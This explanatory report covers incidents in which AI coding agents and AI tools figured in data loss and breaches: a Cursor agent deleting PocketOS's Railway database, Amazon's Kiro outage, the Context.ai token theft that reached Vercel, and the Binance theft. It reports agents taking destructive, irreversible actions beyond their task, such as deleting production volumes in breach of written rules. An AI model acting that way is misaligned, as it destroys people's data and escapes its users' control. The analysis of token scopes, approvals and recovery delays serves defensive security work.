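Some later retellings get the token wrong. Smith (2026), in *The Cursor Agent That Deleted a Startup's Database in 9 Seconds*, writes that the agent found a key to an account on AWS, Amazon's cloud service, but the command Crane published went to Railway and included a Railway token.

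On Saturday morning people arrived at rental offices to collect cars, and the offices had no record of them. Crane spent the day helping his customers rebuild their bookings from payment histories, calendars and confirmation emails. He had restored the service from a three-month-old backup, so newer customers no longer had accounts but were still being billed by the payment system.

Crane asked the agent why it had done this. It replied that it had guessed the deletion would affect only staging, and had neither checked whether the two environments shared the volume nor read Railway's documentation. This is weaker evidence than the confession Crane calls it, because a language model writes such an explanation afterwards, from the text of the session, and it may not match what produced the action. The reply does indicate that the agent was working under written rules against this sort of behaviour.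 One rule it quoted prohibited destructive git commands, which act on a code repository, unless the user asked for them. Deleting a Railway volume is not a git command, so the rule's wording did not cover it, but a sensible employee would have seen that the reason for the rule still applied.

Crane also quotes Cursor's documentation as advertising guardrails that can stop agents from destroying production environments. He adds that in December 2025 a member of Cursor's team acknowledged a critical bug in a mode meant to restrict what agents do, after an agent kept running commands despite its user telling it to run nothing. Tom's Hardware had seen no statement from Cursor or Anthropic about their part in the deletion when the data was recovered (*Victim of AI agent that deleted company's entire database*, 2026).

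### What the token covered

Crane wrote that nobody could restrict a Railway token by operation, environment or resource, so that every token was effectively an administrator's. Railway's reply came from its employee Mahmoud Abdelwahab, in *Your AI wants to nuke your database. Guardrails fix that*, who lists four levels of access:

- An account token covers everything its owner can reach, in every workspace.
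- A workspace token covers one workspace, which a team may share.
- A project token covers one environment in one project, such as staging.
- OAuth gives an outside application the permissions a user has approved.

Crane's token was an account token, the broadest kind. Railway could limit a token to an environment, contrary to Crane's claim, but he was right that its tokens did not distinguish between operations. Abdelwahab concedes that the page for creating tokens did not make the choice between kinds of token obvious, and that the easiest option gave more access than the work required.

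He also says that "the right scope existed", which is only partly true. A token for managing the domains of a live service has to work in the production environment. Project tokens limit which environment can be accessed but not which actions can be taken there, so one that covered production could presumably have deleted the production volume too. A project token for staging would have protected the live database, but it could not have managed the live domains. Following the principle of least privilege would have required a token that could only change domains, which Railway did not offer.

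As of December 2026, Railway's *Public API* still describes its three kinds of API token by the resources they can reach. In August a customer asked on Railway's forum for a read-only token so that an agent could not delete production data. The accepted answer in dimau, *Recommended way to work with Railway through AI Agents*, was that no such token existed. It suggested telling the agent to ask before doing anything destructive, but written instructions had not prevented the PocketOS deletion.

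The OAuth route is better because users choose which projects to share and access tokens expire after an hour. Railway's instructions for AI agents also list separate viewer, member and admin levels for each project. Abdelwahab recommends Railway's MCP connector, which uses OAuth and leaves no token on the computer, and claims that its fixed set of tools makes it "not possible for an agent to go rogue". That holds only if the agent has no other way to reach Railway. The PocketOS agent did not use a connector, and installing one does not remove old account tokens from other files.

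### Why the backups seemed lost

Railway lets customers schedule daily, weekly or monthly backups of a volume. According to Crane, it stored them in the volume itself, so one deletion removed both the data and the backups. Railway's *Backups* warns that wiping a volume deletes all its backups, and the company's guide to Postgres databases says they protect against mistakes in the data, not against deletion of the volume. To protect against deletion, customers need to export the database and keep the copy elsewhere. Crane had no recent copy stored elsewhere, and he thought the warning was buried.

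But Railway also kept off-site "disaster backups" for events such as hardware failure or the loss of a data centre. Abdelwahab explains that the agent's request set off a cascading deletion that made the backups look unavailable in the dashboard, the website where customers manage their projects. For more than 30 hours, Railway could not tell Crane whether it could recover anything. *'Rogue' AI agent went haywire at tech company* (Leib, 2026) reports that Railway then restored the data within 30 minutes of its chief executive, Jake Cooper, contacting Crane on Sunday. Tom's Hardware describes the recovery as apparently complete.

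The half hour covers only the restoration, not the whole outage, and Crane may have been lucky to get the data restored. In *Postgress volume lost*, antjanlaban (2026) describes deleting the wrong volume through the same API call on 13 April, eleven days before the PocketOS incident. That customer, who did not mention an agent, also lost a production database and asked Railway for any copy it had. A Railway employee replied that the deletion was immediate and permanent, and did not mention disaster backups. Railway may have been unable to recover that volume, but Crane's post had over 6.8 million views within days, and a customer with a smaller audience could not count on the same effort.

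The exchange also shows that Railway knew about the danger. Its dashboard kept deleted volumes for 48 hours and emailed the customer a link to restore them, but the API did neither. Railway's API documentation, *Manage Volumes with the Public API*, did state that the call would "permanently delete the volume and all its data", but neither Crane nor the agent had read that warning in time.

Railway extended the 48-hour delay to API deletions within days of the incident, as *Changelog #0288* announced on 1 May, and began delaying the deletion of backups too. The undo feature had flaws. *Detached volumes can't be deleted*, a customer's report, describes five attempts in August to delete a volume. The customer kept trying because the software reported success but the volume stayed on the list. The dashboard did not show volumes that were not attached to a service, so customers could not use it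 to cancel the deletion of those volumes.

A similar delay works well in Railway's own agent, which prepares changes for a person to review before they take effect. In *The railway agent WIPED my production database volume!*, danniel-porto (2026) believed that this agent had erased a database while investigating a crash. Railway replied that the agent had only proposed removing the volume and that the proposal was marked "Discarded".

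### Which single change would have been enough?

At PocketOS, the agent chose to delete a volume, the token allowed it, Railway carried out the request immediately, and the deletion also erased the customer's backups. Changing any one of these four things would have reduced the harm, though by different amounts.

| Change | Would it have prevented the deletion? | Would the data have been safe? |
|---|---|---|
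| The agent stops and reports the credential problem | Yes | Yes |
| The token can only manage domains | Yes | Yes |
| The agent cannot read the file with the token | Yes, unless it finds another token | Same |
| API deletions wait 48 hours | No, but Crane could have undone it | Yes, if someone notices in time |
| A daily backup kept somewhere else | No | All but the last day's changes, at most |

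The token limited to domains is the strongest of these. It would have worked whatever the agent decided or whichever file it opened, without anyone having to notice a problem. Better judgement by the agent would have had the same result that Friday, but Crane could not have relied on it, even after paying for the best model on offer and giving it rules.

Crane could not create such a token, however. He could have kept his existing token out of the agent's reach and stored a recent backup with another company. In his account, he blames Cursor, Railway and the design of the backups, and says much less about these two precautions. He does say that he would never have stored the token had he known what it could do.

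Delaying deletions was the easiest fix for Railway because its dashboard already did this. A delay would also have helped the customer who deleted the wrong volume by hand on 13 April, whereas a more careful agent would not have. Crane asked for a stricter fix, a confirmation that an agent cannot complete by itself, such as a text message to the owner. Approval requests have their own weaknesses, and they would break many legitimate uses of the API because, as Abdelwahab points out, automated scripts depend on getting an immediate result with no person present. Those scripts can keep running if the deletion is only delayed.

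But as with Gemini's calendar events, undoing an action can't make data confidential again once someone has read it. The same account token presumably let its holder read PocketOS's customer records.

### Kiro and the AWS outage of December 2025

Two months before the PocketOS deletion, the Financial Times reported a similar event at Amazon Web Services (AWS). According to four people familiar with the matter, engineers had let Kiro, Amazon's own coding agent, make changes to a system in mid-December 2025. Kiro decided to "delete and recreate the environment", and a service that customers use was interrupted for 13 hours. The Decoder's *AWS AI coding tool decided to "delete and recreate" a customer-facing system* covers both the report and Amazon's replies.

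Amazon published a rebuttal the next day, attributing the interruption to "user error", specifically a misconfigured role (a set of permissions attached to an account). It said the event affected only Cost Explorer, a tool customers use to track their spending, in one of its 39 regions, and that no customer had contacted the company about it. The region was in mainland China. A separate, much larger AWS outage in October disrupted Snapchat and Fortnite, among others. Amazon blamed that one on a bug in its automation software, according to Engadget's *13-hour AWS outage reportedly caused by Amazon's own AI tools*.

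The Financial Times describes what took the system down and Amazon describes why the system permitted it, so most of both accounts can be true. Both are consistent with an agent deleting an environment while working under a role with too many permissions. Amazon told the newspaper that the engineer had "broader permissions than expected". It also called it a "coincidence that AI tools were involved", which accepts that they were. In its rebuttal, Amazon calls the interruption brief but does not dispute that it lasted 13 hours or deny that Kiro chose to delete the environment. GeekWire notes that the newspaper's original story already included Amazon's claim of user error.

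The newspaper's reporting on permissions also supports Amazon's explanation. It reported that AWS treated its AI tools as an extension of the engineer using them and gave them the same permissions. Kiro would therefore have had the engineer's excess permissions too. The newspaper also reported that the engineers did not need a second person's approval, which AWS would normally require.

The accounts conflict more directly over a second incident. Several employees told the Financial Times that another outage had involved Amazon Q Developer, an AI coding assistant. Amazon said in its rebuttal that the claim that a second event affected AWS is "entirely false". It had earlier told the newspaper only that the second incident had not affected a "customer facing AWS service". Both of Amazon's statements would be accurate if a tool disrupted something inside Amazon that AWS customers never use.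 That explanation would fit the employees' description only loosely, since one of them, who called the outages small, spoke of "at least two production outages".

The remaining disagreement is over whether the AI was to blame. Amazon argues that the same thing could have happened with any developer tool or by hand, and says it has seen no evidence that mistakes are more common with AI. The role would have let a person delete the environment, but it is unclear whether an engineer would have thought to do so, and Amazon has published no error rates that would help answer this. Amazon also says that Kiro asks for authorisation by default before it acts, but does not say whether the engineer had switched this off or had approved the deletion.

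AWS's remedy included mandatory peer review for access to production, which protects against bad decisions by someone whose permissions are in order. This suggests that Amazon did not regard the role's permissions as the whole problem. Amazon could reply that review also catches human mistakes, which is true. At PocketOS, peer review would have meant a second person looking at the request before the volume was deleted. Review also slows repairs, including during an outage.

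Outsiders are unlikely to settle the dispute. The newspaper's sources are anonymous, Amazon sells Kiro to its customers, and managers had set a goal for 80% of staff to use it weekly. Amazon wrote an internal report on the outage, but AWS publishes only about one full post-mortem a year, by The Stack's count.

### Bad advice in the online shop

A second dispute, over Amazon's shopping site, followed in March 2026. On one day that month, more than 22,000 users reported problems, and customers could not check out or see prices. *‘Proceed with caution’* (Rogelberg, 2026) cites a Financial Times report that Amazon held a meeting about a "trend of incidents" in which AI-assisted changes were one factor. According to the newspaper, someone deleted the reference to AI from the briefing document before the meeting (Fortune, 2026).

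Amazon answered that only one of the incidents involved an AI tool and that none involved code written by AI. In that case, an engineer followed inaccurate advice that the tool took from an outdated internal wiki. The newsletter Last Week in AWS quotes Amazon as saying the cause was "unrelated to AI", which is hard to reconcile with Amazon's own description of the incident. As at Meta, a person made the change, so restricting the tool's access would not have helped.

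The Financial Times also reported that junior and mid-level engineers would now need a senior colleague to approve AI-assisted changes. Amazon denied this. The denial is consistent with Amazon's earlier announcement of peer review, which concerned production access at AWS, whether a person or an AI made the change.

### Before and after PocketOS

In July 2025 a coding agent from Replit, a service for building software, wiped a production database belonging to SaaStr, a community for software businesses. Landes cites the incident as a precedent for the PocketOS deletion in *'I Violated Every Principle'*. According to Cyera's *The Helpful Agent Problem Part I*, OWASP, a non-profit that publishes widely used lists of software risks, included it in its 2026 list for agents as a failure that involved no attacker.

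Such accidents still happen with newer models. In July 2026 a developer connected Claude Opus 5 directly to the live database of a personal website and let it run commands on its own. SecurityLab's *«База данных уничтожена. Виноват я»* (2026), based on the developer's Reddit post, reports that the agent erased all 22 tables. It ran a command that compares two versions of a database's structure. The command needs a "shadow" database, a scratch copy that it empties before use, and the agent gave it the address of the live one. The agent then stopped, reported the loss and said it was to blame. The developer could recover most of the data.

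A token without permission to delete would also have prevented this, but a filter for dangerous commands might not have, because the command is named for a comparison and only one of its settings made it destructive. To see the danger, a person asked to approve it would have had to know what a shadow database is and recognise the address.

In October 2026, an agent reportedly deleted the final cut of an entire season of a Swedish reality competition (Landymore, 2026, *AI Agent Blamed for Deleting Entire Upcoming Season of TV Show*). Tom's Hardware's *Unsupervised AI agent reportedly deletes TV show’s entire edit weeks before release* reports that the agent had access to the production server and that months of work were lost.

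The largest count of such cases comes from Cyera, a data security company. For *Agent-Inflicted Damage*, Halamish and Tokarev (2026) collected 7,246 public records of AI incidents from September 2023 to May 2026. Their sources included the AI Incident Database, the OECD's trackers, the security press and discussion threads about failures. They used Claude Opus 4.7 to clean the records, filter them for relevance and group them, then reviewed the results by hand. This left 344 verified cases relevant to businesses, including 188 in which an AI system harmed an organisation without any outside attacker.

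Deletion was the most common specific kind of damage, with 65 incidents, most of them caused by coding agents. Thirty incidents took a service or physical system offline, 23 silently corrupted data or results, and 19 cost money, for example when an agent called a paid service in a loop. Access-control failures accounted for 59 and exposed data for 22. These add up to 218, so either some of the 188 cases fall into more than one category or the categories cover a wider set of cases.

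Halamish and Tokarev found only 27 publicly reported cases between January and November 2025, then a sharp rise from December. They attribute the rise to the spread of coding agents in companies, which probably explains much of it. But a post that millions of people read also encourages others to report their own accidents. The study does not measure how many agents were in use or how many tasks they completed, so reports could have risen even if each agent had become safer.

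Some of the study's entries are also questionable. It reports that PocketOS lost some recent data for good, although Crane had announced the data's recovery a month before the study came out. It repeats the Financial Times' account of the Amazon outages but omits Amazon's denial. Two of its examples are not clearly cases of damage to a company: a user's complaint that an agent moved about $1,446 in cryptocurrency between his own accounts, and another complaint about the contents of a Windows computer.

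Cyera also has a product to sell. Its *The Helpful Agent Problem Part III* (2026) belongs to a series that promotes Agent Guardian, which launched two months after the study. Still, the company reasonably argues that the true number is higher, since firms seldom publicise a leaked password or an unauthorised permission change that they quickly reversed. Deletions are harder to hide when customers are waiting at a rental desk, so their share of the public cases probably overstates their share of all the harm agents cause.

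## Outside suppliers: how an AI tool's stolen token led into Vercel

The PocketOS agent found its token in the company's own files, but when employees use an agent run by an outside supplier, the supplier keeps the tokens on its servers, where the customer cannot protect them. In April 2026 Vercel, which hosts websites and applications for other businesses, announced that an intruder had entered its internal systems. The intruder had started with a token stolen from Context.ai, a small company that makes AI agents. The intruder did not have to trick an AI model, and there is no sign that Context.ai's agents misbehaved.

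### Why thieves want a supplier's tokens

Agents that work while their users are away need refresh tokens, so the supplier keeps one for each user, in a form its software can use at any time. If the supplier has 5,000 users, a thief who reaches the stored tokens may get into 5,000 accounts, including some at companies with much better security than the supplier's. The thief's requests attract little attention because they come through an application the customer has already approved. Trend Micro's *The Vercel Breach* (2026) adds that such tokens can survive a password change, often carry broad scopes, and are rarely checked by companies after the first approval.

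Encrypting the tokens helps only if the thief cannot also reach the key, which the supplier's software needs every time it uses a token. Arcade, a vendor with a commercial interest in the subject, says Context.ai kept long-lived refresh tokens for many customers in one shared cloud environment. Context.ai has not disclosed whether it encrypted them. Arcade reasons that, since the stolen tokens worked, either they were not encrypted or the intruder could also reach the key.

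Thieves can also take tokens from the software that uses them. In June 2026 an attacker pushed a code update to Klue, whose Battlecards application connects to Salesforce, where many companies keep customer records. The update could collect the tokens of Klue's customers, according to VPN Central's *Salesforce Disables Klue Battlecards App After OAuth Token Abuse*. Salesforce then cut off the application for everyone. *MCP Security Best Practices After the Mittwald Breach* (David, 2026) describes a flaw in a connector that customers of the German web host Mittwald used to let AI assistants manage their accounts. An attacker exploited the flaw to read the session tokens of people who had used the connector, and compromised 56 customer projects.

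### From Context.ai to Vercel's customers

Context.ai launched its AI Office Suite in June 2025. Anyone could sign up and have agents build presentations, documents and spreadsheets. Users could also let the agents act in other applications. They did this through another company's service, according to Context.ai's *Security Incident Response Statement* (2026).

In March 2026 Context.ai found an intruder in its AWS environment. It hired the security firm CrowdStrike to investigate, told one customer it had identified as affected, and closed the environment, which ended the consumer product. It did not learn until April, partly through information from Vercel, that before the closure the intruder had probably also taken OAuth tokens belonging to some of the suite's users.

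Vercel was not a customer, but at least one of its employees had signed up for the suite with a work account and granted "Allow All" permissions. The token therefore gave access to company data in Google Workspace, Google's office software for businesses. Averlon, a security vendor, notes that consent screens often list permissions as checkboxes. Context.ai's statement does not list the permissions it requested, so it is unclear what "all" included.

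According to Vercel's security bulletin (2026), the attacker then took over the employee's Google Workspace account and used it to get into the employee's Vercel account. From there the attacker reached a Vercel environment and moved through further systems until they could list and decrypt customers' environment variables, the settings in which developers often keep passwords and keys.

Two steps in this account remain unexplained. A stolen token lets a thief use certain scopes, but does not by itself let them sign in as the user. Trend Micro suggests that the attacker may have found passwords in the employee's mail or files, used the Google account to sign in to other services, or gone through another connected tool. Vercel has also not explained how access to one employee's account led to customers' variables. CyberScoop's *Vercel’s security breach started with malware disguised as Roblox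 cheats* reports that the company declined to answer questions. Without these details, outsiders can't tell whether Vercel gave the employee more access than the job required or whether the attacker got past a sensible limit.

According to CyberScoop, each company put at least some of the blame on the other. Context.ai said that Vercel's settings appeared to have let an employee grant such broad permissions, while Vercel traced the incident to "a small, third-party AI tool". Both criticisms seem fair. Context.ai lost the tokens and did not notice for weeks, and Vercel apparently let an employee give an unreviewed supplier access to company data.

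### Which variables the intruder could read

Trend Micro estimates that a project on Vercel commonly has 10 to 30 environment variables, so a company with 50 projects could have 500 to 1,500. Some of those would be ordinary settings, such as a public website's address, rather than secrets.

At the time of the breach, a developer could mark a variable as sensitive. Vercel describes sensitive variables in its teaching material as "write-only", meaning the program can use the value but nobody, including the person who entered it, can view it again.

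| | Ordinary variable | Variable marked sensitive |
|---|---|---|
| Does Vercel encrypt it in storage? | Yes | Yes |
| Can the customer's program use it? | Yes | Yes |
| Can people with access to the project view it later? | Yes | No |
| Did the intruder read it? | Yes, for some customers | Apparently not |

Trend Micro lists the ordinary variables as unencrypted, but Vercel's *Sensitive environment variables are now available* states that the company encrypts all of them, and Trend Micro's own article reports Vercel's chief executive, Guillermo Rauch, saying the same. Encryption protects data from someone who copies the storage without the key. It did not help here because Vercel's systems decrypt ordinary variables for anyone they treat as authorised, which by then included the intruder.

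Vercel treated variables as ordinary unless a developer marked them individually as sensitive. It calls the unmarked ones "non-sensitive", which is misleading because many developers presumably stored passwords in them without ever touching the setting. If the intruder reached a customer's project, that setting determined whether the damage stopped at Vercel or extended to the customer's database, cloud account and payment service.

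Wiz's *Context.ai OAuth Token Compromise* (2026) points out that marking a variable afterwards did not undo the exposure. Customers had to replace each password or key at the service that issued it, then publish their programs again, because earlier versions on Vercel keep using the old value. Vercel warned that deleting a project or even the whole account was not enough, since the stolen keys would still work elsewhere.

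In release notes from about 20 April, Vercel announced that variables added from the command line for live sites and previews would now be sensitive by default. Later it replaced the "sensitive" switch on its website with a choice between Config values, which stay readable, and Secret values, which do not (*Environment variables now use Config and Secret types*). Developers now have to choose a type for every variable, so they are less likely to forget to protect one.

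At the same time, Vercel retired a policy that let companies force every variable for live sites and previews to be sensitive. The policy also hid harmless settings that people needed to check, but it did not rely on each developer to choose correctly. Some older variables are also harder to protect. According to Vercel's *Config and Secret environment variables*, those created by a connected service cannot be changed to Secret in the list. The customer must disconnect the service, replace its secrets and connect it again.

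An intruder who can change the customer's program could presumably make it send out even a Secret, because the program has to read the value. Vercel advised customers to look for unexpected deployments as well as replace their keys.

### What Vercel disclosed, and when

Vercel published its first bulletin on 19 April 2026 and included the identifier of Context.ai's OAuth application so that other companies could search for it in their own accounts. That evening it described how the attack began. It told a "limited subset" of customers to replace their credentials. The next day, after checking with GitHub, Microsoft and others, it reported that nobody had tampered with the software packages it publishes. Tampering was the more frightening possibility because programmers around the world build websites with Vercel's free software, such as Next.js.

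Vercel then searched its logs more widely and published further findings on 22 and 23 April. It had found a small number of additional accounts compromised in the same incident, and some customer accounts with signs of a separate compromise that did not appear to have started on Vercel's systems. It gave no number for either group. TechRadar's *Vercel identifies more accounts 'with evidence of prior compromise' exposed* (2026) reports that Vercel attributed the separate cases to malware or to attackers deceiving people.

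Rauch's comments suggest a closer connection between the two groups. He wrote that the attacker "has been active beyond that startup's compromise" and that malware was searching computers for keys to Vercel accounts. SC Media quotes him as saying that once the attacker had such keys, the logs showed a repeated pattern of rapid requests listing non-sensitive variables. The incidents could still be separate, as the bulletin says, if the same people stole some keys from customers' own computers and reached others through Context.ai.

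Vercel closed the incident on 16 October 2026, 180 days after the first bulletin, saying all remedial work was complete. The bulletin still gives no total for affected customers, and Context.ai's statement gives none for affected users, though Vercel believed the theft could affect hundreds of them across many organisations.

#### Conflicting dates and unproved claims

Early accounts disagreed about when the attack began. On 20 April Trend Micro dated it to June 2024, about 22 months before the disclosure, and marked that date as confirmed. A day later it corrected the date to February 2026, about two months before the disclosure. The original timeline also had the attacker moving from Context.ai into the Vercel employee's account by early 2025, months before the AI Office Suite existed. The difference matters to investigators because Google keeps its OAuth logs for six months by default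 on many plans, so after 22 months the earliest evidence would have been gone.

The February date comes from Hudson Rock's *Vercel Breach Linked to Infostealer Infection at Context.ai* (2026). Hudson Rock, which sells data on stolen credentials, found that Lumma Stealer, a program that collects passwords and tokens, had infected a Context.ai employee's computer. It took logins for Google Workspace and several developer tools. The employee had been looking for cheats for the game Roblox. Hudson Rock considers it "highly probable" that the intruder got in through this infection, because its database contains no other such infection at Context.ai.

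That is good circumstantial evidence, but one firm's database can miss infections. Wiz treats the link as unconfirmed. Trend Micro's corrected timeline marks the infection as confirmed and cites Context.ai among its sources, but Context.ai's statement does not mention malware.

The offer to sell Vercel's data is weaker evidence. TechRadar reports that someone advertised the data on a criminal forum the day before Vercel's announcement. The Hacker News (2026) gives an asking price of $2 million, whereas Trend Micro describes the same sum as an alleged ransom demand. The seller used the name of ShinyHunters, a well-known criminal group, and claimed to have source code, access keys and about 580 employee records. Known members of the group denied involvement, and Austin Larsen, an analyst at Google, called the seller a likely imposter. A seller using a false name could still have real data,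 but no independent party has verified any of it.

Stolen keys may have been circulating before the announcement. One customer said that OpenAI had warned him on 10 April about a leaked key that he had stored only on Vercel. If he was right about where the key was stored, it had leaked at least nine days before Vercel told customers to replace theirs. Trend Micro cautions that this is only one customer's report and does not show that Vercel knew of the breach by then.

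Rauch also suspected that AI had "significantly accelerated" the attackers, citing their speed and their knowledge of Vercel. Ordinary scripts can also list variables quickly, and Vercel has published no evidence showing whether the attackers used AI or only scripts. Mittwald made a similar claim about its intruder, and David says that claim rests only on the timing of entries in Mittwald's logs.

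### The Drift theft of August 2025

Eight months before Vercel's announcement, thieves used tokens from another AI supplier, Salesloft, to reach far more companies. Salesloft, a sales software company, makes Drift, an AI chat agent that handles sales enquiries. To do this, Drift connects to its customers' other systems, including Salesforce.

Salesloft's investigation found that the intruder had access to its GitHub account from March to June 2025, then entered Drift's AWS environment and took customers' OAuth tokens, CyberScoop reports. Salesloft did not explain how the intruder got into the account. According to Google Threat Intelligence Group (2025), the intruder used the tokens from 8 August to at least 18 August to export large volumes of data from customers' Salesforce accounts, and searched the data for credentials to other systems.

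Google knew of more than 700 potentially affected organisations, according to CyberScoop. The Hacker News (2025) reported that 22 companies had confirmed an impact by September. Neither figure is a good estimate of the true number, because the first counts organisations the thief might have reached and the second leaves out those that were still investigating or had chosen not to disclose an impact.

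The Drift tokens led directly to the business records of many companies. One token stolen from Context.ai gave access to one employee's account at Vercel, the only victim of the theft that either company has named. But Vercel holds the keys to other companies' systems, so the harm spread to customers who had never heard of Context.ai. Wiz calls this a "double supply chain attack". A company that bans AI suppliers can still be exposed if its hosting provider's staff use them.

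### Which measures would have helped?

Requiring an administrator's approval would have stopped the attack earliest, provided the administrator refused. Averlon points out that Google Workspace can block any outside application an administrator has not approved, and says this setting would have prevented the employee's grant entirely. But a hurried administrator might have approved a harmless-looking tool for making presentations, and the token would then have been just as useful to the thief. Requiring approval also makes employees wait, and some will avoid the wait by copying work into a personal account.

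Narrower scopes would have limited the damage even if Vercel had approved the tool. An agent that builds presentations can work with Google's drive.file permission. A thief with a token limited to that permission could have read the employee's presentations but not the mailbox, where password-reset messages arrive. It is unclear whether this would have kept the thief out of Vercel, because Vercel has not explained how the stolen token led to the account takeover. Narrower scopes would also have disabled much of the suite's feature for acting in other applications, which was presumably why some people signed up. Only Context.ai could decide which scopes to request, though the employee could refuse them.

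Expiring tokens would have helped less reliably. Access tokens are already short-lived, so the useful limit would be on the refresh token. If Google had required users to renew their consent every 30 days, someone who tried the suite in July 2025 and forgot about it would have had no working token to steal in March 2026. But a user who had renewed the week before the theft would still have been fully exposed, because a thief needs only minutes to use a token. Neither company has said when the Vercel employee signed up or last used the suite. Monthly renewal would also interrupt every legitimate agent that works unattended, and people who saw the same consent screen each month would probably stop reading it.

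Deleting the grants of a discontinued product has almost no such drawback. When Context.ai closed its consumer suite in March, the agents no longer needed access to anybody's account, but shutting down the servers did not cancel the tokens an intruder had already copied. Context.ai could have revoked every token it held as soon as it found the intruder, without first working out which had been copied. Its statement does not mention revoking them all.

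Revocation might have come too late for Vercel. Trend Micro dates the first use of the stolen token to March as well, and public sources don't show whether that was before or after Context.ai discovered the intrusion. Revocation would still have protected any user whose token the thief had not yet tried. Customers can also revoke access themselves, and Trend Micro recommends that administrators do so for any application that nobody has used for 90 days. But that rule would have left the grant in place if the employee had opened the suite even once since the new year.

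## Internal AI tools: the Binance theft

On 29 October 2026, thieves stole about $6.34 billion from Binance, the world's largest cryptocurrency exchange, with the help of an AI tool that Binance ran for its own staff. Vercel's intruder, by contrast, started with an AI tool that another company ran. The FBI blames the Binance theft on a North Korean group called TraderTraitor, and North Korea denies any role (Greig, 2026, *Binance CEO says ‘months-long campaign’ led to $6.3 billion theft*).

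Binance published its findings on X five days after the theft. Anadolu Ajansı's *Binance, uğradığı siber saldırıya dair ilk bulgularını açıkladı* notes that this was a first report and Binance is withholding some technical details so that other attackers cannot use them. Independent security firms are reviewing the incident, but most of what is publicly known still comes from Binance.

### From a job interview to the wallets

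An exchange keeps some of its cryptocurrency in "hot" wallets, which are connected to the internet so that customers can withdraw money quickly. A transfer is valid only if it is signed with the wallet's private key. An internal Binance service produces these signatures, and the thieves needed a way to send it requests. They gained access through the computers of three engineers, whom Binance calls A, B and C.

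| Engineer | How the thieves got into the computer | What it gave them |
|---|---|---|
| A, who ran wallet systems | Tampered download in June, then the AI tool in October | Information about the wallet team, later a token for deploying software |
| B, a software engineer | Sham job interview in September | Access to the internal AI tool |
| C, a wallet developer | The AI tool in October | The computer from which they launched the theft |

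In June, while trying to install a popular AI coding tool, Engineer A clicked on a malicious search advertisement that led to a tampered copy of Homebrew, a program developers use to install other software. Binance noticed, replaced the computer and changed the engineer's credentials, but the attackers had already learned what A did and who A's colleagues were. The coding tool was only the reason for the download, and an engineer installing any other program through Homebrew could have clicked on the same advertisement. Landymore (2026), in *It Turns Out Binance's $6 Billion Hack Happened Because Its Employees Were Vibe Coding*, therefore overstates AI's part in the June incident by blaming employees who let AI write their software.

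*Fake Interview of Software Engineer Led to Binance Mega-Heist* (Muncaster, 2026) gives the most detailed account of the interview. Someone posing as a project director contacted Engineer B through a real job-hunting platform. A fake personnel officer held the first interview and shared a social media account with personal photos and videos to gain the engineer's trust. Near the end of the second interview, the interviewers told B to download an "assignment" onto his work computer. Its code ran while he was setting it up, replaced part of a legitimate development tool and connected the computer to the attackers. Binance's security software did not detect it.

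On 20 October the attackers used the internal AI tool from B's computer to take over A's and C's computers. On A's computer they found a token for deploying containers (packages that hold a program and everything it needs to run). Nine days later they logged on to C's computer, used A's credentials to start a container inside Binance's systems, and ran a script against the signing service.

The wallets began paying out at 20:05 UTC, and within four minutes five of them had sent the thieves 233.46 million units of XRP, one of the larger cryptocurrencies. Binance's *Security Incident Update*, published the next day, reported no evidence that any private key had leaked. The thieves did not need the keys because the service that held them signed the transfers, which made it a confused deputy like Tymshare's compiler.

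The first transfers were worth almost $400 million, about 6% of the total, according to Greig. Most of the loss came after the alarm had gone off. *Binance hackers used fake job interview in $8b attack* (AsiaOne, 2026; the headline figure is in Singapore dollars) reports that the last unauthorised transfer was at 23:56, nearly four hours after the first. Suspending customers' withdrawals did not stop all the transfers, and Binance had to work out new procedures for revoking authorisations while the theft continued. A company that had rehearsed this might have lost far less, even with the same three computers compromised.

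### What the AI tool contributed

The published findings do not cover what the tool was for, which systems it could reach or how it let the attackers into the other computers. It may have had permission to run commands on engineers' machines, or it may have stored credentials for them. Binance's phrase "compromised internal AI tooling" could mean that the attackers typed requests to a model or that they took over the software around it. With access to B's computer, the attackers were able to use the tool to reach two wallet engineers' computers, and no check stopped them.

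The tool contributed a lot to the theft. Engineer A had a new computer and new credentials after the June infection, and there is no sign that anyone deceived A again. The attackers got back in through a colleague's mistake, so the tool undid most of the protection Binance had gained by responding well in June.

Still, the hackers used the tool only for that step. Constantin (2026) writes in *Binance says a fake job interview led to its $6.3B hack* that they used it to take control of the exchange's wallets, but to reach the wallets they also needed A's deployment credentials and their own script. Makhana Mornings' *Binance’s incident report puts developer access in focus* (2026) correctly adds that the findings do not establish that an AI planned or carried out the theft by itself. The danger here came from people who had taken over an employee's access, although some companies have begun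 to treat AI models themselves as possible insider threats.

Binance's first statement pointed only to an engineer's compromised laptop and did not mention the AI tool. By late November, its co-chief executive, Yi He, had said the theft might be connected to overly broad permissions granted when Binance introduced its internal AI tools, according to InternetUA's *Binance пов’язала злам на $6,3 млрд із надмірними дозволами для ШІ* (2026), which cites Yahoo Finance. The final technical cause had not been established.

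Her explanation is plausible, because a company that wants its engineers to adopt a new tool has a reason to connect it to everything they might ask about, and the PocketOS token shows how easily a permission meant for one job can cover many others. But it is only a possible cause, reported second-hand, and it leaves unclear whether the excess permissions belonged to the tool's own account or to the engineers who used it. Binance should narrow the tool's access in the first case, and what each engineer can do through the tool in the second.

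### Why a shared tool joins separate accounts

Companies give engineers separate accounts and computers partly to limit the damage one person's mistake can do. A thief who takes over a website engineer's laptop gets access to the website but needs a separate break-in to reach the wallets.

A tool shared by many engineers can remove this separation in several ways. It may work under its own account, which then needs every permission any of its users might need. It may store a token for each user, as Context.ai did for its customers. Or it may run a small program on each engineer's computer that runs commands from a central server. In each case, the tool has to track who is making each request and refuse anything that person could not do alone. If it doesn't, an attacker can use the least protected account to get into the most powerful one.

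Suppose a company has 40 engineers, two of whom can deploy software to its wallet systems, and each engineer independently has a 1% chance per year of running malicious code. With separate accounts, the chance that a thief gets into a laptop with deployment access is 1 − 0.99², or about 2%. If a shared tool lets the thief move from any laptop to any other, getting into any one of the 40 is enough, and the chance rises to 1 − 0.99⁴⁰, or about 33%. The 1% is invented, but attackers do make many attempts on companies like Binance, which said it had stopped 57 suspected North Korean threats in 2026 alone.

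Joined accounts also weaken the rule that a second person must approve a dangerous action, because the same attacker can control both people's accounts. By 20 October the thieves controlled both A's and C's. If Binance had required one wallet engineer to approve another's deployments, the thieves could perhaps have made the request from A's computer and approved it from C's.

### Was the tool the only novelty?

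Ori Segal, chief executive of the security firm Cybore, thinks the new element was the victim's AI, whereas most experts have worried about attackers' AI. In The Jerusalem Post's *Binance hack exposed risk from its own AI tools, expert says*, he lists the other steps as a poisoned package manager, a fake recruiter, a malicious file, reused credentials and an overly broad deployment permission, and says none of them required a model.

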